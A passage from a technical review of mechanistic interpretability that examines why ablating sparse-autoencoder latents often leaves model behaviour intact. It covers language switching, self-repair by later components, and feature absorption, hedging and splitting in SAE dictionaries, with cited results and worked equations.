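|---|---|---|---|---|
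| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The layer numbers for Llama are less sharp, since its switch to English built up gradually from layer 10 to layer 13.

The tests did not include French. It may well belong with English in the early group, at layers 15 to 17, because that group covers widely used languages written in the Latin script. The late stage seems to matter most for languages in other scripts and for distinguishing closely related languages.

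### Does English take over?

Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as an English default. The copying experiments support this only indirectly, because the donor prompts had asked for English. They show when a request for English takes effect, but they don't test what the model would do if a request for another language were removed.

Better evidence comes from the intermediate layers of unedited runs. Qian and Scherrer used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier layers, to see which words were already probable at each layer. The model was translating English into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. Common English function words had a combined probability of 1.2 per cent at layer 16 and 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent near the end. English became a strong candidate before the last third of the model replaced it with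 Norwegian. Some of this may come from the English source sentence, though Qian and Scherrer cite earlier work that found English in the middle layers for non-English prompts too.

That makes English the best prediction for a model that can no longer produce French. English would already have been a runner-up before the edit, like "habit" in the rhyme, and no other component would need to do more than usual. A close relative such as Spanish is also possible. In some layers, French and Spanish share a latent that supports both languages, and it would survive the removal of a purely French one. In Gemma's ordinary attempts to translate English into Kashmiri, a language it handles very badly, an automatic classifier labelled 91.8 per cent of the outputs as Hindi, which shares the script. Such classifiers confuse related languages, but the outputs were not English.

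Removing the latents for one language does not necessarily make English take over. Qian and Scherrer selected three to seven hand-checked SAE latents per layer, then ablated those for the original target language, added those for English, or did both. Only 0 to 5 per cent of the outputs were in English, the same as without an edit, whereas copying the whole activation produced English in 76 to 97 per cent.

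There are two reasons not to read this as a refutation. First, the edit changed only one token, and attention could bring the information back from the rest of the prompt, which still contained the name of the target language and five examples of it. Second, the latents matched the signal poorly. At layers 15 and 16, the directions of the 50 best latents together captured only about half of the difference between the successful and failing states, compared with 80 per cent at layer 13. Whatever switches the output to English at those layers acts like one direction in the residual stream, but the SAE spreads it across many latents or misses part of it.

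By contrast, fifty latents captured over 90 per cent of the late distinction between closely related languages, but editing them at the final colon didn't change the language. Copying the whole activation there changed it in only a few per cent of cases, so the choice of language probably depends on other positions as well.

A direct test would set the French latent to zero at every token, then to gradually more negative values, and count the languages in the output at each strength. It would need two kinds of prompt, because the model has different alternatives when continuing a French text than when translating an English sentence. If English already appears at zero, that would support the default explanation.

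### Choosing French and knowing French

Chou and colleagues shift one latent by adding a single fixed vector to the activation. That vector can't contain French grammar and vocabulary, so the fluent French that follows has to come from the model's weights, and the latent only brings that knowledge into use. Suppressing the French latent in Gemma 3 reverses this operation. The weights don't change, and the model still uses them to read French.

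The researchers who suppressed that latent ask whether fine-tuning, which changes the weights, might be just as shallow. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* gives a partial answer for models made to unlearn particular facts. The unlearning acted mainly in later layers and left the representations that languages share in early layers largely intact. Adding one steering direction then recovered 50 per cent of the supposedly lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90 per cent in a Gemma model. Since changing the weights can leave this much knowledge in place, there is little reason to think that suppressing one latent removes a language. The latent controls whether the model writes French but does not contain its knowledge of the language, which is elsewhere in the model.

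## Self-repair in later components

A behaviour can survive the removal of a feature through self-repair, in which later components make up for part of the loss. Studies of self-repair are the best source of evidence on rerouting because they compare what later components contribute before and after an ablation. Most of these studies ablate attention heads, whole layers or neurons rather than SAE latents.

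The early studies seemed to show that models contain backup components, which take over when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that these components already counteract the main one in the normal model, and that ablation gives them less to counteract. The behaviour partly survives ablation in both accounts, but other components start to produce it only in the first.

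### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues (2022) first observed self-repair in the name-completion task that Munigety also used on GPT-2 small. They traced which attention heads solve the task and found a group, the name movers, that copies the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with averages, other heads, mostly in layers 10 and 11, began to raise the score of the right name. They called these heads backup name movers. A third group, the negative name movers, normally lowers the right name's score, but lowered it less after the ablation.

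The backup and negative heads both help to restore the right answer. Suppose the ablation removes one logit of support. A backup head whose contribution rises from 0 to +0.5 restores half of it, and so does a negative head whose contribution rises from −0.7 to −0.2. Both satisfy the condition $c_j' > c_j$ that rerouting requires, but only the backup head carries more of the behaviour than before, because the negative head still works against it. A claim of rerouting therefore also requires $c_j'$ to be positive.

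Wang and colleagues suspected that models develop backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely too much on any one of them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls under resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They averaged over 15 replacement prompts because single replacements gave very uneven results.

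In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because later layers also lose the ablated layer's output. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Several late MLP layers also lowered the logit of the top answer less than they had before the ablation.

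At the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, some components raised the answer's logit more and others lowered it less, which together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Attention layers accounted for more of the response after early ablations, but after an ablation at layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs that lowered the answer's logit less than before. The response was also most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance.

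McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a simple model. An earlier component writes $x$, which normally equals some value $u$ that the prompt determines, and a later component adds $f$:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

In the first case, which they call erasure, $f = -x$. The later component always cancels what the earlier one wrote, so removing $x$ also removes the cancellation. In the second, a true backup, $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$, but becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the output of a single ablation.

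DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2 small. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues partly explained the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small in 2023, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) recount in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. One of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, which McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. If an ablation weakens the prediction, the head suppresses it less, and the right name regains some of the score it lost.

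The head does this by applying its usual rule to a weaker input, without any information about the ablation. This explains only part of the backup behaviour, because other heads also start to contribute to predicting the right name.

### Imperfect and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda then tested self-repair on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B, an open model. They ablated one attention head at a time and measured the effect on the logit of the correct next token:

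$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and ablation removes that contribution, $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, but it was rarely complete. It varied a great deal from token to token, from almost none to enough to make the correct token more likely than before the ablation. For some heads that mattered on average, the size of the direct effect didn't predict the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

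Part of it comes from normalisation. Just before the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

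Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale restores more than half of the head's contribution, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged.

In one Pythia-160M head, resample ablation changed the scale in this direction on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation did so on all of them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30 per cent, but they give this figure once as a share of the self-repair and elsewhere as a share of the head's direct effect. They describe it as a rough indication.

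They traced another part of the self-repair to individual neurons in late MLP layers. If an earlier head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, which looks like 70 per cent repair.

When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that restored the most usually behaved in this way. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons that restored the most varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16 per cent of the tokens where repair was strongest. About 40 per cent of the neurons in a final layer also changed slightly, in both directions, so the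 opposing neurons are only part of the response.

### Putting ablations on one scale

Ahmad and colleagues think this apparent noise has a simpler cause. An ablation sets a component to some value, and the same value can be a small change on one prompt and a large one on another. To put these changes on a common scale, they used a task in which every prompt has a natural opposite. The model reads a statement and answers "True" or "False", and each true statement has a false partner that makes a different claim about the same subject in otherwise identical wording.

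The experiments covered Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with between 478 and 598 pairs per model, and used only pairs where the model classified both statements correctly. The verdict margin is the average logit for several spellings of the right answer minus the same average for the wrong answer.

In Llama, one neuron reliably supported the right answer enough to serve as what Ahmad and colleagues call the core. In the other three models, the core was a pair of neurons. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint $m$ is 4, and the difference $\Delta$, which is the partner's activation minus the prompt's own, is −4 for the true statement and +4 for the false one. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ gives a dose

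$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where its activation doesn't distinguish true from false. The table shows what familiar interventions do to this neuron if its average activation over the whole dataset is 5.

| Intervention | New value on the true statement | Dose | New value on the false statement | Dose |
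|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | +0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Swap with the partner | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Zero ablation pushes the neuron past its opposite value on the true statement but strengthens its usual signal on the false one, which is another reason zero need not be neutral. Resample ablation varies even more, because the dose depends on which replacement prompt the researcher draws. If half the replacements are true statements and half are false, the dose is close to +1 or −1, so the ablation either changes almost nothing or reverses the signal.

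The dose from mean ablation also varies widely. In the true/false task, it reached a magnitude of 5.1. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating one of the two main name movers produced a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 per cent for the other. Uneven doses could explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda saw. But Ahmad and colleagues did not reanalyse those experiments, and ordinary text has no ready-made opposite from which to calculate a dose.

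### Counterweights and relays

To measure how a later neuron responds, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose, then replace the later neuron's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core has the same dose relative to that prompt. The neuron's contribution $E$ is the amount by which this replacement lowers the verdict margin. A positive $E$ means that the neuron supports the right answer, and a negative $E$ means that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they propose that

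$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is the neuron's contribution when the core is at its midpoint. The gain $\gamma$ is how much the contribution changes with the dose. A relay has a positive gain and passes the core's signal on, so it contributes less when the signal weakens, while a counterweight has a negative gain and contributes more.

Neuron 8773 in the last layer of Mistral, which promotes the word "false", is a counterweight with a gain of −0.399. Its own term is −0.404 on true statements. In the normal model, the equation gives

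$$E(+1) = -0.404 - 0.399 = -0.803$$

so the neuron lowers the margin by about 0.8 logits. At the midpoint its contribution is −0.404, so it still opposes the right answer, but only half as strongly. At a dose of −1 it is −0.005, and the opposition has gone.

Ahmad and colleagues' main text follows this neuron from −1.5 to +3.2 logits, which sounds like an opponent becoming a strong supporter. Those figures add true and false statements together, and the second comes from a dose of −7, far outside the range where the equation holds. On true statements alone, the predicted and measured values are:

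| Dose | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (opposite statement) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

The line matches the first two rows well partly because Ahmad and colleagues fitted it to these doses and the midpoint. Beyond −1, the real curve first rises above the line and then levels off well below it. Within the range that ordinary statements produce, the neuron stops opposing the answer but never clearly supports it. It substantially supports the answer only at doses of −3 and beyond, where the core's values are more extreme than the opposite statement would produce.

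Gemma has a counterweight that does switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it within the normal range. Neuron 7088 in layer 38 goes from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements when the core takes its opposite value. At that dose, replacing the neuron's activation reduces the model's remaining margin on true statements by 31 per cent. This is rerouting in the strict sense, since the neuron now carries part of the right answer. But its fitted value is still −0.33 at the midpoint, where the core's signal is removed, so the edit has to reverse the signal to cause rerouting.

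### How well the equation fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 later directions to test. Most are neurons, but some are parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. Sixty-eight of the 81 had a gain reliably different from zero.

| Model | Core neurons | Fall in the margin when the core is swapped | Directions with a reliable gain | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
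| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Total | | | 68 of 81 | 52 | 16 | |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the falls of 52.7 to 56.6 per cent as the core's share of the verdict. This probably overstates the share, because the swap reverses the core's signal instead of removing it. Swapping every activation in the model would turn the margin into its negative, a fall of 200 per cent. If effects are additive, the core's share is half the reported figure, or a little over a quarter. That is still remarkable for one or two neurons, but most of the verdict would then come from the rest of the model.

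The count of 68 includes any direction whose gain was clearly not zero, even if a straight line fitted its responses badly. The last column is a better test of the line. The researchers fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The line explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. For one of Mistral's strongest counterweights, however, the line predicted the responses no better than their average did.

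These new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve should fit them fairly well. A quadratic curve fit considerably better than the straight line, although the curvature was small. This suggests that the response is gradual and roughly proportional rather than exactly linear.

The fits also use averages over hundreds of prompts. If a neuron switched on abruptly, but at a different dose on each prompt, its average could still rise smoothly. Repeating the analysis on single prompts would rule this out.

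Other checks suggest that the gains are properties of the models rather than artefacts of the method. Each later neuron has fixed weights that determine which directions it reads from the residual stream. Neurons whose weights more closely matched the direction the core writes tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match predicts the size of the gain but not its sign, so it doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicts the neuron's normal contribution about equally well. The main counterweights respond in the same way in the base versions of all four models, so assistant training did not create them.

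Normalisation explains very little of the response. Ahmad and colleagues tested one counterweight in each model except Mistral, and normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change. That maximum was at a dose of −7, and the largest share at −1 was 0.6 per cent. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30 per cent. They replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which often reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its opposite value, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm.

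### Released opposition or a backup switched on

The true/false results show the same pattern as the late MLPs in Chinchilla and the opposing neurons in Pythia. In the normal model, a component opposes an earlier signal. When an edit weakens that signal, the component opposes it less, so the edit weakens the original answer less than expected, even though nothing new supports that answer.

The backup heads and attention layer 20 in Chinchilla are harder cases, because they seemed to do more of the original work. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 small with 300 pairs of name-completion prompts, using the two main name movers in layer 9 as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers that earlier researchers had linked to the task, seven followed the equation, including five of the seven backup heads. All seven that followed it had negative gains. The copy-suppression head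 had the strongest gain, at −0.886, and the strongest backup head had a gain of −0.127.

Two of the three remaining heads hardly responded. The third, another negative name mover, had a curved response because it depended on the core mainly through the copy-suppression head. When Ahmad and colleagues fixed the copy-suppression head at its opposite value as well, the third head's response became nearly straight.

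They conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of something already active in the normal model. This is convincing for the copy-suppression head. For the backup heads, a negative gain shows only that they contribute more as the name movers' signal weakens. Such a head could either normally oppose the right name or be able to copy names but do so less while the name movers are working.

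Some evidence supports the second possibility. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads copy names in ordinary text. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names too. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it writes a signal that keeps later ones from repeating it. They call the broader idea iterative inference, in which each layer improves on a running guess at the next token, so a later layer can often do what an earlier one failed to do.

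Ahmad and colleagues' results fit this suggestion fairly well. A backup head's gain was larger when, judging by the weights, the name movers' output had more influence on where that head attends. We would expect this if the name movers' output stops later heads from attending to the name, but ten heads are too few to settle the matter.

In Mistral, neuron 4907 in layer 24 shows how a gradual response can look like a backup. It has an own term of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093. According to the equation, it contributes almost nothing in the normal model, 0.095 at the midpoint and 0.188 when the core takes its opposite value. A researcher who compared only the normal model with one ablation would see a nearly inactive neuron start to support the answer. This is rerouting by the strict definition, although the neuron has a negative gain and counts as a counterweight in Ahmad and colleagues' terms.

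Rerouting therefore doesn't require a switch, because the connection to the core can exist all along and a component can still carry more of the behaviour after the edit than before. "Released opposition" accurately describes neurons whose contribution goes from negative towards zero, but it is misleading for neurons that start near zero and become positive.

### How far the result extends

For the true/false task, Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". The test would therefore have missed any backup without such a readable label. The proportion of counterweights to relays also reflects this choice, so it is weak evidence about late neurons in general. In GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had chosen the heads, there were no relays.

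Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may have no connection to the core in the normal model and become active only after an ablation, and their results don't exclude this. The best test would be to replace the output of layer 18 in Chinchilla gradually, instead of all at once, and measure the response of attention layer 20. Layer 20 would be a real switch if its contribution stayed unchanged until layer 18's output was nearly gone and then rose sharply.

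The main experiments also measure a single token with two possible answers. Writing a story or a paragraph in French involves many tokens, and an early change affects everything that follows. One gain may not be able to describe a component throughout such a text.

Ahmad and colleagues have not tested SAE latents either. The equation could apply to them, since a latent also has an activation and a fixed direction. A French latent would be a good first case because translations provide natural pairs of sentences. A researcher could change the latent's activation in steps from its value on a French sentence to its value on the English translation, and measure how later latents respond at each step.

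The equation makes no reliable predictions outside the range from −1 to +1, and many of the edits in earlier experiments, such as the clamp at −20 on the biology latent, probably lie well outside it. Still, the measurements at extreme doses suggest that self-repair works against a replacement behaviour. By a dose of −3, the reversed core signal had switched all four models to the wrong verdict on average, while their main counterweights were pushing towards the right one.

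## One concept spread over several dictionary entries

Self-repair inside the model is one reason ablating a latent can have little effect. Another is that the SAE's dictionary may divide a concept among several latents, even if the model represents that concept as one direction.

### A latent that misses "short"

The best-studied examples come from spelling, where it is easy to check whether a latent fires on the right words. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of single-token words. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word, then looked for SAE latents that matched each probe.

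In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S. It is inactive on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Another latent, 1085, is active on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation is about five times as large, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to "short" as latent 6510 adds to other S words.

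Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered the score of the right letter, relative to the average of the others, by more than 6 logits. No other latent had an effect close to 0.5 logits. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from latent 1085 before ablating it, the effect disappeared. The model was getting the letter from a latent that seems to be about one word. They call this "feature absorption".

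Ablating latent 6510 on "short" changes nothing, because the latent's activation there is already zero. The model still answers S, which could be mistaken for rerouting. Negative clamping would also leave the word's representation unchanged, whereas projecting out the S direction or steering negatively would change it. Absorption may be one reason why Danilov and colleagues saw clear effects when they steered latents whose ablation changed little, though this is a guess.

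### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

An SAE's sparsity penalty grows with its total activation. Suppose $f_S$ is the direction for "starts with S", $f_w$ is the direction for everything else about the word "short", and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation for "short" is $f_S + f_w$, and for simplicity the activation for "sun" is $f_S$.

The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. In the absorbed dictionary, the first latent still writes $f_S$ but reads $f_S - f_w$, and the second reads $f_w$ but writes $f_w + f_S$. On "short", the first latent's activation is

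$$(f_S - f_w)\cdot(f_S + f_w) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

and the second latent rebuilds the whole vector alone.

| Dictionary | Word | "S" latent | "short" latent | Reconstruction | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | sun | 1 | 0 | exact | 1 |
| Separate | short | 1 | 1 | exact | 2 |
| Absorbed | sun | 1 | 0 | exact | 1 |
| Absorbed | short | 0 | 1 | exact | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). If $p_1$ is the probability of an S word other than "short" and $p_2$ is the probability of "short", the expected total activation is

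$$p_1 + (2-\delta)\,p_2$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Many SAEs also force each latent's written direction to have length 1. The second latent then needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, which is still cheaper than 2.

Absorption reduces the number of active latents only because the word "short" always starts with the letter S. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial features and found that it recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Absorption was partial when the general feature varied in strength. Its latent typically stayed on, with an activation of 0.22, when both features were present, and switched off only when the general feature was weaker than usual.

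### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where the probe gave the right letter but all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a case only if one other latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and had a much larger ablation effect than any other. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma models, and some of their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption.

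In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (2026) reports first-letter absorption rates for SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The rate was 12.7 per cent in an SAE with an average of 22 latents active per token, and 1.0 per cent in one with 445. The mean rate was 3.2 per cent. Absorption at these rates explains why an ablation fails on particular words, but not why it would fail on most words.

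The true rates could be higher because the original measure misses cases where several latents share the letter or the main latent stays weakly active. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, introduced a broader measure that includes both. It calculates how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction and requires no ablation.

Dvořák tested whether this projection measure reports too much absorption. He tested a different property, whether a word starts with a capital letter, using a version of the measure that looks for a single dominant substitute. It flagged 12 per cent of 130 cases, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. The ablation measure found no absorption in 727 candidate words for Gemma-2-2B or in 273 for Gemma-2-9B. The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91 per cent of the time, and the ablation measure did detect absorption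 for spelling at the same layer, at a rate of 4.5 per cent.

The two measures clearly disagree, but the data don't show that the projection measure over-reports. If several latents carry capitalisation together, as Dvořák suspects, none of them will have a dominant ablation effect, and the ablation measure will return zero by design. The excess over random directions is also small. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (7.7 to 19.1 per cent and 1.4 to 8.1 per cent), and the result comes from one property in one family of models. The zero is still the more useful number for planning an ablation, because it means removing a single substitute latent is unlikely to change the answer.

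Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model gives. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for a random other letter to its usual value. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but some words switched completely and others not at all. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, since zeroing a latent that is already inactive leaves the original letter in place.

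### Wide and narrow dictionaries

Feature splitting is a milder problem that also becomes more common in wide dictionaries. In an SAE at layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Ablating the first does not affect capitalised words, so in a test that mixes the two, the concept seems to depend only partly on that latent. Splitting is fairly easy to detect. Adding the second latent to a classifier for L raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01.

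Narrow dictionaries can also fail by mixing correlated features in one latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two artificial features. Feature 1 was present in 25 per cent of inputs, and feature 2 in a fifth of those. The latent learned feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2. This mixture lowers the reconstruction error. For an SAE that encodes and decodes along the same direction and has no bias term, the average squared error is 0.050 with a pure feature-1 latent and 0.038 with the best mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the mixed latent is active no more often than the pure one.

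If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent contains a *negative* amount of the one it should ignore. Its direction is then $d = f_1 - \varepsilon f_2$, and setting its activation $a$ to zero gives

$$h - a\,d = h - a f_1 + a\varepsilon f_2$$

Zero ablation removes feature 1 and adds some of feature 2, so it could produce a replacement behaviour without pushing the latent below zero. Languages are a plausible case, since text is usually in only one language at a time. A French latent from a narrow dictionary might include a small negative English component, and deleting the latent would then favour English. This is an inference from the toy result, and the size of any such effect in a real model is unknown.

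To measure hedging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to an existing SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They found far more of this shift in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute that such links use.

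| Problem | Where it is worst | Effect of zero-ablating the general latent |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Wide dictionaries | Works on some kinds of example and does nothing on the rest |
| Absorption | Wide, sparse dictionaries | Does nothing on words whose own latent carries the concept |
| Hedging | Narrow dictionaries | Also removes or adds part of a related concept |

A medium-width dictionary reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. Removing several latents at once handles splitting fairly well. It handles absorption only if the set includes the right word latents, and removing those may remove the words as well.

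### Latents for single words

If dictionaries divide broad concepts unpredictably, latents for single words should be the easiest to test. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents from six models for ones that respond to a single token and its variants. The SAEs came from three families: Gemma Scope and a similar set for GPT-2 small; LlamaScope; and community SAEs that use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents.

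Researchers set each selected single-token latent to zero wherever it was active and measured the change in its token's logit. For each layer, they compared the results with those for other latents of similar strength. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the single-token latents lowered their token's logit significantly more than removing the comparison latents did.

This count is of layers rather than latents, and a significant average effect can be small. For latents that respond to content nouns, the largest group, the average drop was 0.063 logits, and only 13 per cent of them changed the logit by more than 0.1. Latents for numbers had a larger average effect, 0.522 logits. So the latents usually contribute to their tokens' logits, but few of these results show that a latent is necessary.

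The selection method could also account for part of the effect. Cho and colleagues chose latents whose directions resembled a token's embedding, and such a direction may raise that token's logit directly. However, the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests against control latents with similar alignment.

The results varied by model and SAE family:

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Layers whose ablation significantly changed a later layer's readout | Latents whose token roughly kept its rank |
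|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

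For the last column, Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens at the edited layer and checked whether the token's rank stayed within about twice its earlier value. They call this recovery and describe other features as compensating. But no later component has run at that point, so the test can't show rerouting. The token keeps its rank either because the rest of the activation already supports it, which is redundancy, or because the latent contributed little in the first place.

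The effect of ablating a latent also depended on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, the average drop in the final logit grew from 0.006 for ablations in the first quarter of the layers to 0.182 in the last quarter. However, early ablations disrupted later layers about 16 times as much as late ones did. An early latent affects the output mostly through later computation, while a late one affects it almost directly.

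LlamaScope's high redundancy could be due to the dictionary or to the models, because in these full-depth tests Cho and colleagues used LlamaScope only on the last two models and the other families only on Gemma. Gemma-3-1B allows a fairer test of whether a latent's importance depends on the dictionary, because both of its dictionaries describe the same network. Ablation had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with one dictionary and in 18 of 25 with the other.

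The reason for that difference is unclear. In 627 pairs of latents matched by token, BatchTopK latents had larger effects than Gemma Scope latents, which use an activation function called JumpReLU. In a smaller test that changed only the activation function, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than TopK ones, though the evidence was weak ($p = 0.036$). Training data, dictionary width or other details of the training recipe could still explain the difference.

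### The same recipe with a different seed

Two SAEs with the same model, layer, width and training recipe can still differ if they use different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much this affects ablation. The experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP, which encode images, so the results may not carry over to language models.

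Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and paired each sampled latent with its closest counterpart in every other SAE. If ablating the first latent changes the encoder's output by $\delta$, and ablating its counterpart changes it by $\delta'$, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A counterpart with the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

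| Setting | Latents in the SAE | Active latents per token | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
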